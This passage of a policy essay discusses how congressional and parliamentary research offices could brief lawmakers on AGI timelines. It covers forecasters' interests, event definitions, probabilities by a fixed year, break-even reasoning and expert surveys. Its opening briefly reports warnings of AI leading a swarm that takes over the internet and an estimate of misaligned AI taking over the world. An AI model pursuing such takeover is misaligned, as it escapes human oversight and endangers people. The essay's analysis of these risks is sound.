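Amodei's interests became harder to read in September 2026, when he asked the whole industry to slow down. According to the Associated Press, critics had dismissed earlier warnings as hype. A slowdown would delay Anthropic's products, which counts against that explanation, but he wanted rivals to slow down too, and that would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone. An analyst can't determine his motives, but she can record his warning that within six to 12 months AI could be capable of leading a swarm that takes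 over the internet, and check it in September 2027.

Critics have interests as well. *My AI Predictions for 2027* admits that its author imagined spending Christmas 2027 "gloating about how right I was". Researchers who have built careers on a rival approach to AI might also prefer late dates, as might campaigners who oppose new regulation or want lawmakers to focus on present harms. Safety researchers have the opposite incentive, because early dates make their work look more urgent. Yet Redwood's post argued that Amodei had overstated what AI was doing, even though its author gives misaligned AI about a 20% chance of taking over the world within ten years. An analyst can reasonably give extra weight to a claim that runs against the speaker's interest.

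Knowing what a forecaster stands to gain helps an analyst decide what to check, but she still has to check it. AI developers stood to gain from high revenue forecasts for 2025, but actual revenue was nearly twice what the surveyed forecasters expected.

### Who chooses the tests?

Choosing the tests is itself a judgement that can favour one side. Tests that reward numbers and near-term deadlines favour people who answer forecasting surveys over someone like Alexandr Wang, who told Congress that AGI was too ill-defined for predictions to be of much use. Smaller choices can also affect the result, such as which of the three averages to use for *AI 2027* or how to count Anthropic's code. An analyst who chose her tests after seeing the results could make almost any forecaster look bad.

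She can answer much of this objection by publishing the tests before she applies them. Lawmakers from every party, companies and their critics could then object to a test without knowing exactly whom it would hurt. GAO already publishes a handbook of methods for its technology assessments. If two scoring methods are reasonable, she can report both results, as the AI Futures Project did. She also shouldn't count declining to give a date as a failure, because someone who thinks the question has no clear answer hasn't made a forecast.

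Publishing the tests would not make them perfectly neutral. Company executives are already known for making many of the boldest short-range predictions, so people could guess that a test of past records would hurt executives most. Companies can also afford more people to argue over the wording. Criteria fixed in advance sometimes fail, too. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covered top scores before September 2026, and the platform later annulled the item on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark.

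But an analyst who refuses to set tests still has to decide whom to quote, and she will probably choose the most prominent people. That choice is also a judgement about which forecasts deserve attention, and nobody can contest her reasons if she never writes them down.

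## What would a better calibrated briefing on AGI contain?

An analyst could tell lawmakers in about 300 words what each forecaster expects, how likely it is by a fixed year, where that probability came from and when to check it again. Existing CRS, GAO and POST rules allow most of this.

### Rewriting a typical sentence

A briefing that says "Some experts expect AGI within years, others in decades" doesn't tell readers how likely either forecast is, or whether both groups mean the same thing by AGI. Officials and think tanks often say something similar. Kanishka Narayan, a UK technology minister, told Parliament in January 2026 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI, and gave no dates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which summarizes a roundtable in the US Capitol, is more specific. It contrasts Sam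 Altman's suggestion that AGI could arrive this decade with sceptics' estimates of 10 to 20 years, but it leaves out the same two pieces of information.

The analyst should first state which event a forecast refers to. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, cites this 69-year gap. Some researchers say AGI already exists under a looser definition, which requires only that it perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers in an October 2026 survey by the news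 site Cybernews held this view.

Some forecasters don't define AGI at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ended his latest list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining it, so people will be able to argue about whether it came true.

A revised draft might say, "Some experts expect AI to outperform skilled people across non-physical work within years, others in decades." The words "non-physical work" exclude factory robots from the question. A hearing on cybersecurity might need a narrower event, which senators can plan for without agreeing on what AGI means. For example, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked senators what the government would do if a company's new model could supply "the equivalent of one million computer programmers", all as capable as the top 1%.

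Next, the analyst should group the forecasts by event. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is for AI that can take over the coding at an AI company. Lee reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, expects this in 2028. The draft would then read, "Some forecasters expect AI to take over coding at AI companies by about 2028. Forecasts for AI that outperforms skilled people across non-physical work run from the late 2020s to 2050 and beyond." Readers can see that the coding forecast doesn't contradict the later ones. Sarma and colleagues also separate the date when a capability first exists from the date when it changes the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

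Some forecasts fit a group only loosely. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years and defines it as the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), his proposed test is to train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did. An analyst can still include his date but should say that his test is harder than the others, since almost no human would pass it.

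Then she can replace the dates with each forecaster's chance of the event by the same year, so readers can see how far apart the forecasters are. The end of 2032 is convenient because two major sources have figures close to it. The draft becomes, "AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave this about a 25% chance by the early 2030s. Metaculus gives it about 50% by the end of 2032, and the head of Anthropic at least 70%."

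Such numbers look more exact than they are. Playtech's 22.3%, for example, represents 23 people, and even if Cybernews had drawn the respondents at random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. An analyst can avoid most of this false precision by rounding, giving several figures together and saying that confidence in all of them is low. Writing "in decades" also avoids it, but is too vague for readers to use.

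Readers also need to know how each source reached its number and what it has to gain. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make him wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Events the leaders predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. If the same held for Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035, though nobody has tested the rule on forecasts that long. Todd argued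 in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the finding supports his earlier view, but he also scored his own forecasts as too slow.

The briefing would then give a weight-of-evidence statement: "Most of these sources put the chance by the end of 2032 at 50% or less, but nobody has a record of forecasting AGI, so confidence is low." This agrees with 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reviewed five groups of forecasters, found none especially reliable, and concluded that they neither rule early AGI in nor rule it out. Sarma and colleagues have little confidence in specific dates but more in the general shift towards earlier ones, because several methods show it. Their confidence in the shift may be too high, since they also warn that forecasters share social networks and can make the same mistakes.

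This sentence is the most likely to provoke political retaliation, because some lawmakers will think the figure too low and others too high. The analyst can reduce the risk by counting and listing published forecasts so that anyone can repeat the count, but careful methods have not always protected CRS analysts.

The briefing should also list developments that would change its forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would make a long wait for AGI less plausible: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They advise against tying automatic policy responses to such developments, because AI has already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable and policy changed little. But a staffer who sees one of these developments in the news will know that the briefing needs checking.

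Finally, the analyst should print the date of writing and a review date. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide. By October 2026 he was saying two to three, which moves the middle of his range about four years earlier in ten months. (The Free Press Journal notes that outlets disagree about his previous estimates.) In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the next year. But forecasts also move later. According to FutureSearch, which tracks named forecasters, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. A reader with an old briefing therefore can't guess which way to correct it. If an office can't promise a review, it can print an expiry date instead.

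### The model briefing

The text below is an illustration and does not come from CRS, GAO or POST.

> **When could AI outperform skilled people at non-physical work?** (Written 30 November 2026; review by 1 March 2027.) "AGI" has no agreed meaning. Here it means AI that outperforms skilled people across mainly non-physical work. AI may take over coding sooner and physical work later. The following forecasts are for similar but not identical events. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, was 70–80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields by March 2029. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, predicted human-level AI by 2028 or 2029, without giving a probability. Both men know about unreleased systems, and both companies sell AI. As of July 2026, Metaculus, an open forecasting site, gave a 50% chance by October 2032, using a test that includes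 a robotics task. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave about 25% by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047, but changes in wording moved answers by 10 to 15 years. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April–May 2026 gave answers that imply roughly 40% by 2050. Only Amodei's figure implies a chance above 50% by the end of 2032. In the past 18 months company leaders' short-range forecasts were slightly too early, and most other people's were too late. Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI, so confidence in all these figures is low. Early dates would become more likely if AI completed software projects lasting several weeks without help, or did most AI research. Late dates would become more likely if much larger training runs brought little improvement on unfamiliar problems. Whether to prepare also depends on what preparation costs and what it could prevent, which lawmakers must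 judge.

### Why a probability matters more than a date

Two forecasters can agree on a median date for AGI and still disagree about the next few years. Suppose both have a median of 2050 and their uncertainty follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 8 years for one and 20 for the other. The first gives AGI about a 1% chance of arriving by 2032, and the second gives it 18%. A briefing that included only the shared median would leave out the difference that matters most to a legislature deciding what to do now.

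Forecasters can also disagree about the date but agree on what to do. Suppose a programme costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20 if AGI arrived by 2032. If the chance of that is *p*, the expected loss without the programme is 20*p*, so the programme pays when:

20*p* > 1, or *p* > 5%

For any cost *C* and avoidable loss *L*, the break-even probability is *C*/*L*.

| Chance of AGI by 2032 | Expected loss without the programme | Cost of the programme | Does it pay? |
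|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| 25% | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| 75% | 15 | 1 | Yes |

The AI researchers, the Metaculus forecasters and Amodei would all support this programme, although their dates are many years apart. But forecasters won't always agree on what to support. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance and experts as a whole gave it 3%, both below a 5% threshold, while the five AI specialists among the experts gave it 9%.

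The example assumes that AGI is certain to cause the loss if nobody prepares, that the programme is certain to prevent it, and that the programme doesn't affect when AGI arrives. It also assumes that lawmakers can measure the cost and the loss in the same units, care only about the average outcome, and can't postpone the decision.

Relaxing these assumptions can change the answer. If AGI had only a one-in-four chance of causing the loss, the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%. If the programme then prevented the loss only half the time, the threshold would be 40%. The programme would be worth its cost at the Metaculus figure of 50% but not at the researchers' 25%, so the disagreement about dates would again affect the decision.

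Lawmakers may also be able to delay the programme. If a 25% chance of AGI is spread evenly over six years, the chance in each year is about 4%. A one-year delay would then add about 0.8 units of expected loss and save at most 1 unit of cost. Delaying makes sense only if lawmakers are very likely to learn during that year that the programme isn't needed.

For some decisions, the chance of a particular harm is more useful than the chance of AGI, because less capable AI could cause the same harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about harm directly in May and June 2026, including under particular scenarios for AI progress. Experts and superforecasters both thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. An analyst writing about disaster planning could start with those forecasts and leave out AGI.

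Sarma and colleagues give a good argument against using the threshold carelessly. The harm from preparing too much is spread out and harder to picture than the harm from being unprepared. Badly designed rules could favour large companies over start-ups or discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. Someone who assumes a large enough loss can also justify almost any precaution. If the assumed loss were 1,000 instead of 20, the programme would be worthwhile at a chance of just 0.1%.

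So the analyst shouldn't choose the cost or the loss herself. She can print the formula with a few examples and let lawmakers put in their own figures. Two members who accept the same 25% may still vote differently because one expects a much larger loss. They would then at least know that they disagree about the stakes and not about when AGI will arrive.

Some preparation, such as hiring government staff who can test AI systems, would be useful whenever AGI arrived. Participants at the roundtable described by the Federation of American Scientists strongly supported such "no-regrets" measures despite disagreeing about timelines. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-hosted and funded the event, so people worried about AI may have been overrepresented. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, however, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with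 how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### What could each body change now?

CRS, GAO and POST could make most of these changes without a new mandate. In the table, "now" means that the published rules don't appear to prevent the change. This is an interpretation, since none of the three has ruled on a briefing like this one.

| Change | CRS | GAO | POST |
|---|---|---|---|
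| Name the event and group forecasts by it | Now | Now | Now |
| Quote outside probabilities for a fixed year | Now | Now | Now |
| State each source's method and interest | Now, if internal reviewers accept it | Now | Now, though the source may see the draft |
| Add a weight-of-evidence statement | Statute allows it; custom may not | Now | Now as a description of the evidence, but not as POST's own conclusion |
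| List signs to watch | Now | Now | Now |
| Print a review date and keep to it | Now | Now | Can print the date now; regular updates need more resources |
| Show the break-even formula | Now | Now, alongside policy options | Now, among policy considerations |
| Survey experts once | Now, if staff have time | Now | Now, on a small scale |
| Run a permanent expert panel | New mandate and money | New money, probably a new mandate | New mandate and money |
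| Publish an in-house probability | Statute allows it; custom discourages it | Now, in technology assessments | New editorial guidance |

POST's limits are the clearest because its head has described them in detail. In *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, Bennett (2026) says POST tells authors to use the most robust evidence but not to add conclusions or recommendations of their own. Its suggested headings include the quality of the evidence and "timescales for deployment", so a section on when AGI might arrive would fit. Each briefing has a summary of 300 to 600 words, about the length of the model above. The summary can't contain footnotes or references, so authors would have to name their sources in the text. That would help busy readers, many of whom may read only the summary.

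POST's outside reviewers include any contributor the draft mentions by name or institution, and they have ten working days to comment. A company that contributed to a briefing on company forecasts could therefore ask POST to soften the sentence about its financial interest. POST limits reviewers to commenting on impartiality, accuracy and focus, and it could reasonably refuse. A draft also goes through internal review and a final check by Bennett, and a briefing usually takes three to six months in total. Hassabis shortened his forecast between May and October 2026, so an author should recheck every forecast in the final week.

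### Where would the numbers come from?

Quoting outside forecasts is the easiest method, and an analyst could do it this week. But she can't choose the questions the forecasters answered, so she has to compare forecasts of different events. FutureSearch had this problem when it compared named forecasters using one definition, the automation of most purely cognitive work, and admitted that the definition was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. An analyst can also influence the result by choosing which forecasts to quote. For example, the model briefing would look different if it included the October 2026 Cybernews survey, in which about 47% of researchers thought AGI already existed or would arrive within two years.

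An office could commission a survey of experts, known as an expert elicitation, and set the question itself. It would define one event and one or two target years, then choose experts with different backgrounds and views. The experts would give their probabilities and reasons privately, read each other's reasons without names attached, and answer again. The office would publish the median, the middle half of the answers and the rules it used to choose the experts.

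Public bodies already do some of this. GAO interviewed, surveyed and met with experts from government, universities, industry and non-profit groups for a framework on competition in AI published in May 2026. GAO says the framework has analysts choose indicators before they analyse any data. An AGI survey could use a similar step to choose which signs to watch. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) offers another model. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where Karger works, published the paper with a notice that the views were the authors' and not necessarily the bank's.

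A small survey would give only a rough answer. POST's fellows conduct at most 15 interviews for a briefing, and experts can differ widely even on well-defined questions. In a survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. If opinion on AGI were as divided and roughly followed a bell curve, the median of 15 randomly chosen experts would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. POST couldn't use such a survey to tell 25% from 35%, but it could probably tell whether experts thought the chance was far above 5%.

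An in-house estimate would be the most useful if it were good, because an analyst could account for differing definitions, old surveys and financial interests. It would also be the riskiest for her office, which critics could blame for the number. GAO has a larger technical staff than CRS, so it is better placed to try. Even GAO would start with no record of accuracy in forecasting AI, but it could build one by first forecasting events that will be settled within a year or two, such as scores on new tests of AI systems.

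A number may gain authority once an official body prints it. "A survey found 25%" can become "CRS says 25%" by the time a member repeats it at a hearing, and people could still call the results of the Chicago Fed's paper the Fed's forecast despite the notice on it. Official numbers could also affect the outcomes they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up AI development. Analysts can make misquotation harder by putting the source, event and year in the same sentence as every figure. They should also avoid averaging the figures, because an average has no outside source and would look like CRS's own estimate.

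For now, the best choice for a legislative analysis office is to quote several outside forecasts in routine briefings and commission a survey when a major bill depends on when AGI arrives. A committee's leaders from both parties could request the survey together and approve the question before anyone sees the answers. That would give the office some protection from retaliation, although either side could still attack a result it disliked. The office can wait to make its own estimates until it has tested itself on easier questions.

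### A test on legislative staff

Researchers could extend the earlier idea of testing opposing quotations on legislative staff to the whole briefing. They would randomly give staff from both parties one of three texts of about equal length:

1. The typical sentence, with neutral background on AI.
2. The model briefing with words such as "likely" and "some chance" in place of probabilities.
3. The complete model briefing.

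Comparing the second and third texts would show the effect of the numbers, since the texts would otherwise be identical. Within each group, half the copies would carry the CRS name and the rest no name, to test whether the CRS name makes readers trust the forecasts more.

After reading, staff would decide whether to fund four imaginary programmes with different costs and avoidable losses. All participants would first read the same explanation of the break-even rule. They would give their own probability for AGI by the end of 2032 only after making their choices. A choice would count as consistent if the participant funded a programme with a break-even point below that probability or rejected one with a break-even point above it. Researchers could therefore score the decisions without knowing when AGI will arrive. Researchers would also ask participants whether AI taking over coding in 2028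 would contradict a forecast of AGI in 2050, how fair the text seemed and how much they trusted its publisher.

Two months later, participants would give their probability again and name the source of any figure they remembered. This would test whether they remembered a company's forecast as fact or a survey result as CRS's own estimate.

Suppose half the staff who read the worded version made at least three consistent choices out of four. Researchers would need about 170 people per version, or 510 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. If 30% of participants dropped out before the second round, researchers would have to recruit about 730 to end up with 510. CRS could help by inviting offices that have already asked it questions about technology, though staff who agreed might be unusually interested in AI.

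The researchers should publish in advance what results would count as failure. If readers of the complete briefing made no more consistent choices than readers of the worded version, printing the probabilities wouldn't be worth the political risk. The proposal would also fail if trust in CRS fell sharply among staff of one party, or if many readers later remembered Amodei's 70–80% as CRS's own forecast. If any of these happened, analysts should keep the definitions, sources and review date but leave out the probabilities.
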